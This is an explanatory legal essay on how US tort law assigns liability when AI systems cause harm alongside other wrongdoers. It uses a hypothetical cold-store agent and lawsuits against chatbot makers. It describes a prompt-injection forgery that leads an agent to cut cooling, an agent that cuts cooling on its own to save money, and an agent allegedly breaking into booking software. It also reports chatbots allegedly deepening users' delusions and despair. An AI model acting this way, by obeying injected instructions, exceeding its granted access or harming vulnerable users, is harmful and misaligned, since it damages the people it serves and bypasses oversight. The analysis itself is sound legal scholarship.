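# Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm after someone else has done wrong

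## What does the law ask when a harm has several authors?

People who suffer a loss in which an AI system played a part often have to rely on tort law, which lets injured people claim money from those who wrongfully caused the injury. Several parties tend to contribute to such losses. Someone may have deceived or misused the system, one company built it, another deployed it, and the victim may have been careless too. American courts handle these cases mostly with doctrines that judges developed for road accidents, faulty machines and careless employees.

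An invented case, the cold store, illustrates most of the difficulties. A company leaves the controls of its refrigerated store to an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with tools over several steps towards a goal. A saboteur sends the agent a forged maintenance message. The agent obeys it and switches off the cooling, and a customer's medicines, worth $100,000, spoil. Three other parties could have prevented this. The company that runs the store (the deployer, which puts the agent to work and sets its powers) had let the agent act without asking anyone to confirm. The company that built the agent (the developer) had not hardened it against forged messages. The customer had ignored a temperature alarm.

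The saboteur is the obvious culprit but may be the least useful person to sue, since he may be abroad, untraceable or penniless. The customer will therefore turn to the two companies. Each will point to the saboteur, the other company and the alarm.

### The parts of a negligence claim

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or to property. Tort claims are civil, so although a prosecutor may seek to jail the saboteur, the customer has to bring its own suit to recover the value of the medicines. Most American tort law is state law, and judges made much of it case by case, so details differ between states.

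Where the parties have a contract, its terms matter first. The customer has a storage agreement with the deployer, and the deployer has a licence from the developer. Either contract may cap what one side owes the other. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of mock jurors, leaves the split between developer and deployer largely to such agreements, because both are likely to be corporations that can bargain over risk. The customer has no agreement with the developer or the saboteur, so it would have to sue them in tort.

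The saboteur meant to do damage, so he committed an intentional tort, and a court may order him to pay punitive damages on top of the value of the goods. The customer would ordinarily sue the companies for negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take and so harming someone to whom the defendant owed that care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, covers sellers of defective products, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability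 on its makers.

A negligence claim has five parts: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. The customer has to prove all five against each company separately.

Duty is easy to show against the deployer, because it took the customer's goods into its keeping. The developer may never have heard of the customer, but a person whose activity creates a risk of physical injury or property damage generally owes reasonable care even to strangers, as a driver does to a pedestrian. The customer's claim is much stronger because the medicines are physical property. Negligence law mostly gives no remedy for "pure economic loss", which is money lost without damage to the claimant's own body or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by people who had hired a steamboat and lost the use of it after a dry dock carelessly damaged the propeller,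 because the boat belonged to someone else. By the same rule, a pharmacy that had hoped to buy the ruined medicines and lost sales as a result would probably recover nothing.

That rule is a bigger obstacle to claims involving AI agents, because many of them handle money and messages but never goods. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that carelessly releases a sales agent, which then defrauds a buyer. The buyer has lost only money, so under current doctrine he has no negligence claim against the developer. If the agent in the cold store had left the cooling alone and paid a forged invoice with the customer's money, the customer's claim against the developer might well fail at this step.

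Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. The deployer needs only a phone call to have a human confirm before an agent cuts the cooling, and the goods can spoil quickly, so a jury could readily find the deployer careless for omitting that check. The case against the developer is harder to judge because the customer must show what protection against forged messages a reasonable developer would have built in, and the industry's norms are still forming.

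The agent's behaviour does not settle whether the developer or the deployer was careless. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who obtains instructions for a chemical weapon by persuading a model that she wants to defend against one. Even if the model was as wary as a reasonable person would be, the developer may have been negligent if it lacked reasonable monitoring that would have exposed her purpose. Likewise, the deployer in the cold store case may have been careless to let the agent act on a single message, even if the forgery would have fooled a careful engineer.

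The customer must next tie each breach to the loss, in two steps. The first is to show factual cause, meaning that the loss would not have occurred but for the defendant's act. Without the forged message, the agent would have left the cooling on. A confirmation step would probably have led someone to notice that nobody had ordered maintenance. A hardened agent might have rejected the message. If the customer had answered the alarm, it might have moved the medicines in time. If all of that is true, the saboteur, the deployer, the developer and the customer are each a factual cause of the whole loss, and the test does not rank them.

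The but-for test also requires a judgement about events that did not happen, which is difficult when the system is opaque. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed this in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers the test generally flexible enough for AI but expects problems of evidence where nobody can establish what the system would otherwise have done.

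Factual cause alone would cover far too many people. The loss would also not have happened without the shop that sold the saboteur his computer, or the wholesaler that sent the medicines to this store and not another. Proximate cause limits who is liable. The Congressional Research Service says it requires the link between breach and injury to be sufficiently direct as a matter of public policy, which typically means that defendants answer for injuries they could reasonably anticipate. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines the limit more exactly in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that courts often consult but need not follow. Steenson (2023) explains that the Restatement keeps the but-for test, moves foreseeability from the duty question to breach, and replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability".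 Under the Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful.

Letting an agent cut the cooling based on one message was careless because goods might spoil, and goods did spoil. Suppose the driver who came to collect the ruined medicines crashed on the way home. The shutdown would be a factual cause of the crash, since he would otherwise not have been on that road. It would not be a proximate cause, because road accidents are not among the risks that justify a confirmation step. The deployer's better argument is that a criminal's act came between its carelessness and the loss and was a superseding cause, which frees the earlier wrongdoer from liability.

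Damage, the last part, is easy to show here. Compensatory damages are meant to cover the claimant's full loss, so the claim is for $100,000 before any reduction for the ignored alarm.

### Why every claim runs to a person or a company

The agent switched off the cooling, but it is not a defendant because an AI system is not a legal person. Only a legal person can sue, be held liable or own money to pay damages. Humans are legal persons, and so are corporations, which gradually gained the ability to hold property, sign contracts and answer for harm. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that, in tort law, an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate a victim, so responsibility for what it does must pass to a human or a corporation. Even if a court could rule against the cooling agent, the judgment would be worthless because the agent owns nothing.

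English law gives the same answer. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's careless work, which means it pays for the employee's wrong even if it took every care itself. On the taskforce's reading, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's actions as such, because the system owes no duties that it could break. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) also reports this reading. It means the customer must show that the companies themselves were careless, and cannot argue that the agent was careless and its "employer" must pay. Some American scholars would extend vicarious liability to AI systems.

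Several states have gone further and written the exclusion into statute. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or both, or that contain related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Tennessee's act, which became law in April 2026, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and every type of machine from the word "person" in the state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

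One worry behind these bills is that an AI company could escape liability by shifting the blame to a machine without assets. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that the law can already hold several parties responsible, and that a ban on AI personhood does not make any company more accountable. Some scholars argue instead that agents may need legal personhood like that of corporations, so that the law can give them incentives to act safely. Others fear that personhood would let AI systems lawfully accumulate wealth and power. In the cold store case, the claim currently lies against the saboteur, the deployer and the developer, with or without a statute.

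### Five kinds of chain

Cases with several authors differ in who goes wrong first, and how.

- A careless person creates a danger and the AI system reacts badly to it: a haulier leaves an unlit lorry across a lane at night, and a self-driving car swerves round it into a cyclist.
- A criminal deceives the AI system, as the saboteur does when he plants false instructions in the material the cooling agent reads, a technique that engineers call prompt injection.
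- A user orders the harm: a fraudster has an AI tool clone a woman's voice from her online videos and uses it to fake her kidnapping, a scam much like one that Nguyen and colleagues put before their mock jurors.
- Another agent passes on an error: a stock-keeping agent wrongly reports that the store is empty, and the cooling agent relies on the report and shuts the cooling down.
- The AI system errs first and a person does the final harm: a chatbot endorses a psychotic user's belief that his mother is conspiring to kill him, and he kills her, an example Ramakrishnan takes from allegations in a December 2025 suit against OpenAI.

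The companies may make two arguments from the order of events. The first is that the saboteur's forgery came before the agent's shutdown, so he started the trouble and should bear the loss. The second is that his crime came between their carelessness and the loss, because the developer had already sold an unhardened agent and the deployer had already left out a confirmation step. The law answers these arguments with separate doctrines, and a defendant may try both.

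### Who is liable, and for how much

Tort law has never required that one party answer for all of a harm, though public debate tends to look for one. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the usual choice as binary, with either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the system responsible for everything. Yet even a small incident can involve several companies. Axios reports that a man in Australia left it to his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took someone else's place. The model maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user might each bear some of the blame.

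In such a case, a court must decide who is liable and how to divide the loss among the liable parties. Liability depends on the five parts of the claim, and when there are several wrongdoers, proximate cause usually matters most. To divide the loss, jurors typically assign percentages of fault, including the victim's, and state rules then determine how much the victim can collect from each defendant. In some states, a developer with a small share of the fault may owe nearly the whole sum, while the saboteur who deserves most of the blame pays nothing.

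The main subject is the common law of the United States, with European Union law for comparison. American doctrine on AI is still developing. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project its council approved in October 2024, aims to derive principles for AI harms from existing tort law. In the European Union, a directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

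## When does a later act free an earlier wrongdoer from liability?

An intervening act is one that comes between a wrong and the harm, and most intervening acts leave the earlier wrongdoer liable. If a careless driver knocks down a pedestrian and another car runs over her as she lies in the road, the first driver is normally liable for both sets of injuries. A later act that does free the earlier wrongdoer is called a superseding cause. Courts have changed their views on which acts qualify, and the two most recent Restatements give different tests.

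### The last wrongdoer

In explaining their reforms, the Reporters, the scholars who drafted the *Restatement (Third)*, said that judges once looked for the "final" cause of an injury and held only that person liable. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, a 2009 paper by the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky, retold this history with some scepticism and illustrated it with a train.

A train engineer neglects to sound the horn at a level crossing. An inattentive motorist drives onto the track and is killed, though the horn would have prevented the accident. Under the old rule, his family recovers nothing because he was the final cause of his own death. Lawyers called this contributory negligence, and it barred a careless victim's whole claim. If the motorist had instead stopped properly and a second driver had carelessly bumped his car onto the track, his family would still have no claim against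 the engineer, because the second driver's later carelessness superseded the engineer's. If the second driver had no money, the family would bear the loss.

Abrams (2023) argues in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* that a court should work back from the injury through its causes, nearest first, and move to a more distant cause only if there is a reason not to stop. If one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab someone, the court would ordinarily stop at the stabber. The person who left the knife would then not be liable, however foreseeable the stabbing was, because the stabber bears the responsibility.

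Courts moved away from the old rule in stages. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a derailed tank car spilled petrol into a Louisville street, and a man struck a match that set it alight. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway would be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a conductor put a woman off a train at an unsafe place between stops, and men raped her as she walked to a station. The Virginia court repeated the general rule that a stranger's independent wrong ends the earlier party's responsibility, but refused to apply it where the earlier party's carelessness consisted of exposing the victim to that very wrong.

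### The factors in the Restatement (Second)

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute published in 1965, turned these cases into a set of rules. Under section 442, a court deciding whether a later act is superseding considers:

- whether it brought about a different kind of harm from the one that the defendant's carelessness would otherwise have caused;
- whether the act or its consequences look extraordinary in hindsight;
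- whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant created, or was a normal result of that situation;
- whether a third person acted or merely failed to act;
- whether the third person wronged the victim and is liable to him;
- how blameworthy the third person was.

The section assigns no weights to these factors, so two courts could apply them to the same facts and disagree. The sections that follow are more definite. Normal reactions to a danger, such as a panicked swerve or an attempted rescue, do not free the defendant from liability. Under section 447, a later person's carelessness does not free the defendant if the defendant should have expected it, or if a reasonable person who knew the situation would not have found it highly extraordinary.

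Section 448 is more favourable to defendants when the later act is a crime or a deliberate wrong. Such an act normally frees the defendant from liability, even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant should have realised that someone might take that opportunity.

Under Section 449, the most important rule for AI cases, a later act does not free the defendant from liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent. This holds whether the act is innocent, careless or criminal. For example, if a hotel gives a guest a room with a broken lock and a thief gets in, the theft does not free the hotel from liability, because the risk of theft is what made it negligent to provide that room.

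New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). Felix was installing a gas main under a street and had put only one wooden barricade in front of the excavation. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed through the barricade. His car hit a worker and a kettle of liquid enamel heated to 400 degrees Fahrenheit, which splashed over the worker and set him on fire. Felix argued that the driver's neglect superseded its own.

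The court upheld the verdict against Felix. Contractors put solid barriers around worksites to keep cars out. The jury could therefore find that a car entering the site was a foreseeable result of not having one. It did not matter that Felix could not have predicted the seizure or the kettle. The court added that a judge may clear a defendant of liability without a jury when the later act is extraordinary, or independent of the defendant's conduct and far removed from it.

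### The risk test in the Restatement (Third)

The *Restatement (Third)* replaced the list of factors with one test. Section 29 limits liability to physical harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies the same limit, regardless of who acted last, when a force of nature or another person's independent act also helped to cause the harm.

At the level crossing, the engineer is therefore liable in both versions. Engineers sound the horn because people wander onto the track or end up there through someone else's fault, and one of these risks came about in each version. The jury then divides fault by percentage between the engineer and the inattentive motorist in the first version, and between the engineer and the driver who pushed the car in the second.

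Goldberg and Zipursky give two more versions of the case in which the test does free the defendant. This time the motorist's car stalls on the track because of a manufacturing defect, and his family sues the carmaker. In one version, the engineer has plenty of time to stop but runs the car down on purpose. In the other, a sinkhole opens without warning and swallows the car. Section 34 frees the carmaker in both cases. The defect was wrongful because a stalled car may cause ordinary collisions, and that risk does not include a murderous engineer or a sinkhole. The engineer's malice matters only because it is as hard to foresee as the sinkhole.

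Two other sections extend the test. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows or combines with someone else's misconduct. Section 37 keeps the traditional rule that people have no general duty to protect strangers, but only for people whose conduct has not created a risk of physical harm. Anyone who has made another person's wrongdoing more likely therefore owes ordinary care to the eventual victim.

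The Reporters had several reasons for the change. They thought it false that an injury has one final cause. They also thought percentages of fault worked better than an all-or-nothing rule, though courts disagree about whether percentages make superseding cause unnecessary altogether. Finally, the old rule let a judge who found a final cause dismiss a case before trial, whereas jurors normally decide whether a harm fell within the risk. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that nobody has systematically studied whether judges take too many cases away from juries.

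### Is enabling a wrong the same as committing one?

The law professor Robert Rabin named the idea behind section 19 in a 1999 essay, *Enabling Torts*. One of his examples was *Vince v. Wilson* (1989). A woman gave her grandnephew money for a car although she knew he had no licence, had failed several driving tests and abused drugs or alcohol. He drove recklessly and injured his passenger. The Vermont Supreme Court allowed the passenger to sue both the great-aunt and the dealer who sold the car.

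If enabling someone else's wrong were ordinary negligence, liability would be very broad. Goldberg and Zipursky describe a man who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage, and a woman who meets a date in a bar where her violent ex-boyfriend sometimes drinks. If the friend runs into someone, or the ex-boyfriend beats up the date, the man or the woman could be sued under sections 19, 34 and 37. American courts have rejected claims closely resembling both.

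Courts have often refused to hold sellers and manufacturers liable for harm done by the people who use their products. Most states that have considered the matter hold that the seller of a car is not liable for the buyer's bad driving, whatever the seller knew about the buyer, because a seller gives up control of the car. Courts have also rejected crash victims' suits against phone makers over distracted drivers. New York's highest court in 2001 and the Illinois Supreme Court in 2004 rejected suits against gun manufacturers over criminal shootings, and Congress largely barred such suits in 2005.

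The cases on private hosts who let guests drink and drive support the same conclusion. By 1993 only four US state high courts had been willing to hold hosts liable, and legislatures had overridden or modified two of those decisions. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest drove away from a bring-your-own-drink New Year's party with probably three times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood, killed one person and badly injured three. The hosts knew that he tended to drink too much. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that they were not liable, reasoning that an adult guest "does not park his autonomy at the door".

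A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to manufacturers in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued companies that made the kind of fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they could have made it harder to turn into an explosive. The court affirmed the dismissal of the suit, holding that the companies had no duty to guard against such misuse and that the bombers' acts superseded any fault in the product. The bombers were criminals who had to process an ordinary farm product before it could do any harm, whereas the driver in *Derdiarian* was careless and the missing barrier was meant to stop cars like his.

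A defender of the *Restatement (Third)* could accept the result in *Arcadian* and say that selling ordinary fertiliser was never careless, so there was no breach. Goldberg and Zipursky anticipate this answer and point out that courts in such cases relied instead on duty and proximate cause, and that breach is normally a question for jurors. A plaintiff could also produce evidence of carelessness, for instance that a phone maker could have packed a hands-free kit in every box.

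Goldberg and Zipursky find that when courts do hold the earlier party liable, the courts rely on one of three narrower grounds. In some cases the earlier party's conduct was dangerous whether or not anyone else did wrong, such as running a silent train. In others the two wrongdoers acted together, so the law treats the act of one as the act of both. For example, it treats a man who hires someone to carry out an attack as having committed the attack himself. In the remaining cases the earlier party had a special duty to protect the victim or to control the wrongdoer. Goldberg and Zipursky put *Hines* in this group because a railway must protect its passengers, and they conclude that the court would have freed the railway if the woman had not been a passenger.

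Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, also doubts that the risk test describes American law. He treats superseding cause as a separate limit on liability and finds that this approach fits the outcomes of cases better than the single test that the Restatements' drafters have long promoted.

Not all of the more recent cases support the critics. Abrams discusses *Maynard v. Snapchat*, which concerned a Snapchat feature that let users record their speed on a photo or video. A woman using it drove into the back of another car at 107 miles per hour and badly hurt its driver. The trial court threw out the claim against Snapchat, partly because it found that her criminal speeding, her breach of the app's terms of use and her disregard of a pop-up warning each broke the chain of causation. In 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back, holding that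 the question was whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen an appreciable risk of harm from the design. One dissenting judge thought the court should give some weight to the criminal nature of the driving.

The two approaches usually give the same result in ordinary accidents, since Goldberg and Zipursky would also hold the careless engineer liable. They differ when the defendant's only fault was making someone else's wrongdoing easier. AI companies will often be in that position, and the outcome may depend on which state's court hears the case.

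### The saboteur blames the agent

The saboteur in the cold-store example is also an earlier wrongdoer, because he sent the forged message before the agent switched off the cooling. He cannot escape liability by arguing that the message did nothing by itself and that the agent chose to act on it. It is uncertain whether an AI system's decision can count as an intervening act, but his argument fails even if it can.

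Under the *Restatement (Second)*, the shutdown is a normal result of the situation he created, and it led to the kind of harm that the forgery threatened. The result is the same under section 449, since the message was dangerous because the agent was likely to obey it. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, spoiled goods are the most obvious of the risks that made his conduct wrongful.

The saboteur also meant to do the damage. Section 33 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes a person who intentionally causes harm liable for it even if it was unlikely to happen, so he would still owe the customer $100,000 if the agent would have obeyed only one such message in a thousand. The company's failure to require confirmation does not free him either, because another person's failure to prevent a harm does not ordinarily supersede the wrong that threatened it. The company may be liable alongside him.

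A careless sender is more likely to escape liability. Suppose a maintenance contractor sends a genuine shutdown notice to the wrong store, and the agent acts on it without checking the address. The contractor is still liable for the spoiled medicines, because it is not extraordinary for the recipient of an official notice to follow it. But suppose the agent responds to the notice by transferring the customer's deposit to a stranger. The risk of such a transfer is not a reason to take care in addressing a maintenance notice. The loss is therefore outside the risk under the *Restatement (Third)*, and under section 442 it is both extraordinary and different in kind. The contractor would probably escape liability for the lost deposit.

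### When the chatbot comes first and a person acts last

In the lawsuits over chatbots and deaths, a person dies by suicide or kills someone after the AI system produces its output. The company is therefore the earlier party, and it can argue that the final act was someone else's.

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they saw it as the person's own decision. Section 455 of the *Restatement (Second)* makes an exception where the defendant's negligence caused a mental illness that left the person unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court applied a similar rule to negligence but held that a defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress could be liable without proof of such an impulse.

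Another exception covers hospitals and jails, which must take care to prevent the suicide of people they hold and know to be at risk. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court declined to impose a comparable duty on church counsellors who had advised a man who later killed himself. A chatbot maker could cite *Nally* to argue that talking with a troubled person creates no duty to prevent that person's suicide. The families say the product itself deepened the despair or delusion, so they would likely answer that their complaint is not about a failure to rescue.

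If a court accepts that description, the risk test favours the families. A design that deepens despair is careless largely because users may harm themselves, so suicide is among the risks that made it wrongful. The narrower grounds that Goldberg and Zipursky list would need more argument, and the user's age would matter. They accept that an adult who hosts a party for teenagers may have a duty to supervise them that a host does not owe to adult guests. They also accept that a doctor may be liable for failing to warn a patient that a drug causes drowsiness, because the doctor knows something the patient does not. A family could argue that a chatbot company likewise knows how its product affects vulnerable users when those users do not.

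Active encouragement would also help the family. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find an employee driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off course, killing a man. The California Supreme Court held the station liable. Goldberg and Zipursky consider the case close to a drag race because the broadcasts urged listeners on. In a drag race, both drivers are liable for a crash.

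### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app where users talk with artificial characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the case, the complaint described his death as the predictable result of months of manipulation by the app's characters. That description gives her an answer to the claim that the suicide was a superseding cause.

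On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies and Google. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and all claims against Google's parent company (MLex, *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide*, 2025). She was not persuaded by the defendants' argument that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech, and she refused to rule out Google's liability for aiding Character.AI (Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*, 2025).

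A judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true. The ruling therefore let Garcia try to prove that the chatbot caused her son's death, but did not decide whether it had. Eric Goldman warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had considered the evidence. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

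The suits against OpenAI over its chatbot ChatGPT are further from a decision on causation, and no ruling reported by early December 2026 settles whether a user's suicide or violence frees the company from liability. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination were wrongful-death claims, for users aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

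In one of these cases, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after the 16-year-old's suicide in April 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. These arguments mainly concern factual cause and whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

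OpenAI's filing also listed misuse, unauthorised use and unforeseeable use as possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. Arguing unforeseeable use is close to a superseding-cause defence, while arguing misuse could also assign Raine a share of the fault. Snapchat similarly relied on its terms of use, but the Georgia Supreme Court did not accept that the driver's breach of them ended the case. California courts need not follow Georgia's, and Raine's case involves a suicide rather than a car crash.

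The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, may find factual cause easier to argue. He had no history of mental illness, and police found no family or emotional reason for his suicide, according to a press release by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father's suit was among those still before the San Francisco court on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the litigation.

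A chatbot user may kill someone who never used the chatbot. In the example Ramakrishnan cites, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and the administrator of his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt or dismiss the federal case because it overlapped with the state case.

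Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused the killing is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the suicide, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other. The order concerns where the cases should proceed and does not decide causation. But his reasoning fits the risk test, under which a company could be liable for one death and not the other, depending on which dangers made its design careless.

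OpenAI has made a different argument about the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman suing in a Florida federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court agrees that there was no duty, it will not need to decide whether the gunman's crime was a superseding cause. In *Arcadian*, the fertiliser companies won both on duty and on superseding cause.

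Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. The complaints cite suicides and violence as examples of harm, but a state can argue that a safety claim misled the public without having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

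## Can an AI system's own decision free the people behind it?

In the suits over chatbots, the companies point to what a person did after the system produced its output. When an AI agent acts on the world directly, its company may have nothing to point to except the agent's own decision. Suppose there is no saboteur in the cold-store example. The deployer tells the agent to keep the electricity bill down, and one night the agent works out from the tariffs that switching off the cooling would save the most money, so it does. The medicines spoil, though nobody at either company wanted or expected this.

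The developer could argue that the agent's decision was a superseding cause, which is an independent, unforeseeable act that follows a defendant's carelessness. It would say that the decision was independent of the developer and that even the engineers who built the agent could not have predicted it. The developer would then be free from liability, however careless its testing was. The deployer could make the same argument about its failure to require confirmation.

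*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) shows that several scholars have taken steps toward the view that an AI system's own decision can free the people behind it. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee behaviour that the system's own builders could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland think that an AI system's unforeseeable acts often break the causal link between a human error and the injury. Mark Chinen thinks that a system's independent learning can make it nearly impossible to say whose fault caused the harm. They mostly offer these arguments as reasons to change the law, but a defendant could use them to escape liability under current law.

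In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required him to ask before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on the subject, describes the case and reports no known instance of such a defence succeeding.

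### Independence and surprise are not enough

The argument overstates the rule on superseding causes. The driver's seizure in *Derdiarian* was independent and unpredictable, yet Felix was liable, because a car entering the site was one of the hazards that made it careless to put up only a single barricade. Spoiled goods are the most obvious hazard of giving an agent control over a refrigerated store, so the agent's surprising behavior would not by itself free the developer.

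It is also doubtful that the decision was independent. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, it matters whether the later act arose independently of the situation the defendant created. Here the developer trained the agent, and the deployer gave it a goal and connected it to the cooling. Ramakrishnan stresses that a developer has a closer connection to an agent's misconduct than an employer has to an employee's, because the developer made the agent and its dispositions.

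Abungu takes this further with an idea from the law professor Andrew Selbst and two co-authors. Engineers design by abstraction, describing a component only by what goes in, what comes out and how the two relate. For example, the designer of a coffee machine takes water and beans as inputs and leaves out where they come from. In setting each of these boundaries, the designer chooses which problems to deal with.

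Abungu argues that the opacity and autonomy of AI agents result from developers' choices. Developers use networks with billions of interacting parameters because these perform better than simpler models people can inspect. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the system find its own ways of earning it, so they cannot predict what it will do in every situation. A developer that gave up predictability for performance should not be able to use unpredictability as an excuse.

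He considers three replies. The first is that unpredictability is inherent in the technology. He finds this only partly persuasive, because developers could take known risks into account when they draw their boundaries. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on research into how their models work, but he answers that they treat this research as secondary to performance. The third is that the whole industry builds systems this way, but American courts have long held that an industry's custom can be careless.

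Abungu's argument is weakest in the alternatives he offers, such as decision trees and rule-based systems. None of them could read maintenance messages and run a store, so the developer could only build an unpredictable agent or build none. That may be a better argument for strict liability than for calling the design careless. On superseding cause, however, Abungu needs to show only that the developer knowingly released a system whose exact behaviour it could not predict. In that case, the agent's surprising decision came from the situation the developer created.

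### Tool, storm, animal, employee or person

The answer depends largely on what the law compares the AI system's decision to. For existing AI products, the closest comparison may be a tool that malfunctions. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer cannot claim that the failure superseded its own carelessness. The failure is not an intervening act, so the manufacturer's liability depends on whether it was careless and whether better brakes would have prevented the crash.

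A company has a slightly better defence if the agent's decision resembles a natural event. Such an event frees a careless builder only if the damage lies outside the risks that made the building unsafe. The builder of a weak roof is liable when an ordinary gale tears it off, but would not be liable if a sinkhole swallowed the house. The agent's decision would therefore free the company only if the harm lay outside the risks that made the company's conduct careless.

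The law on animals already deals with creatures that act unpredictably and cannot be sued. A victim sues the owner, who is not freed by the animal's own decision to bite. The owner is liable for failing to control the animal and, if he knew it was abnormally dangerous, is liable even without carelessness. The comparison with AI has limits where the loss is only money. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the market. Someone who trades on those remarks and loses money has no claim against the trader, even if the loss was foreseeable.

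Treating the agent as an employee would be worst for the companies, because vicarious liability would make them pay for wrongs the agent committed in the course of its job, even if they had been careful. The law professor Anat Lior has proposed this approach for AI systems, but Ramakrishnan argues against it.

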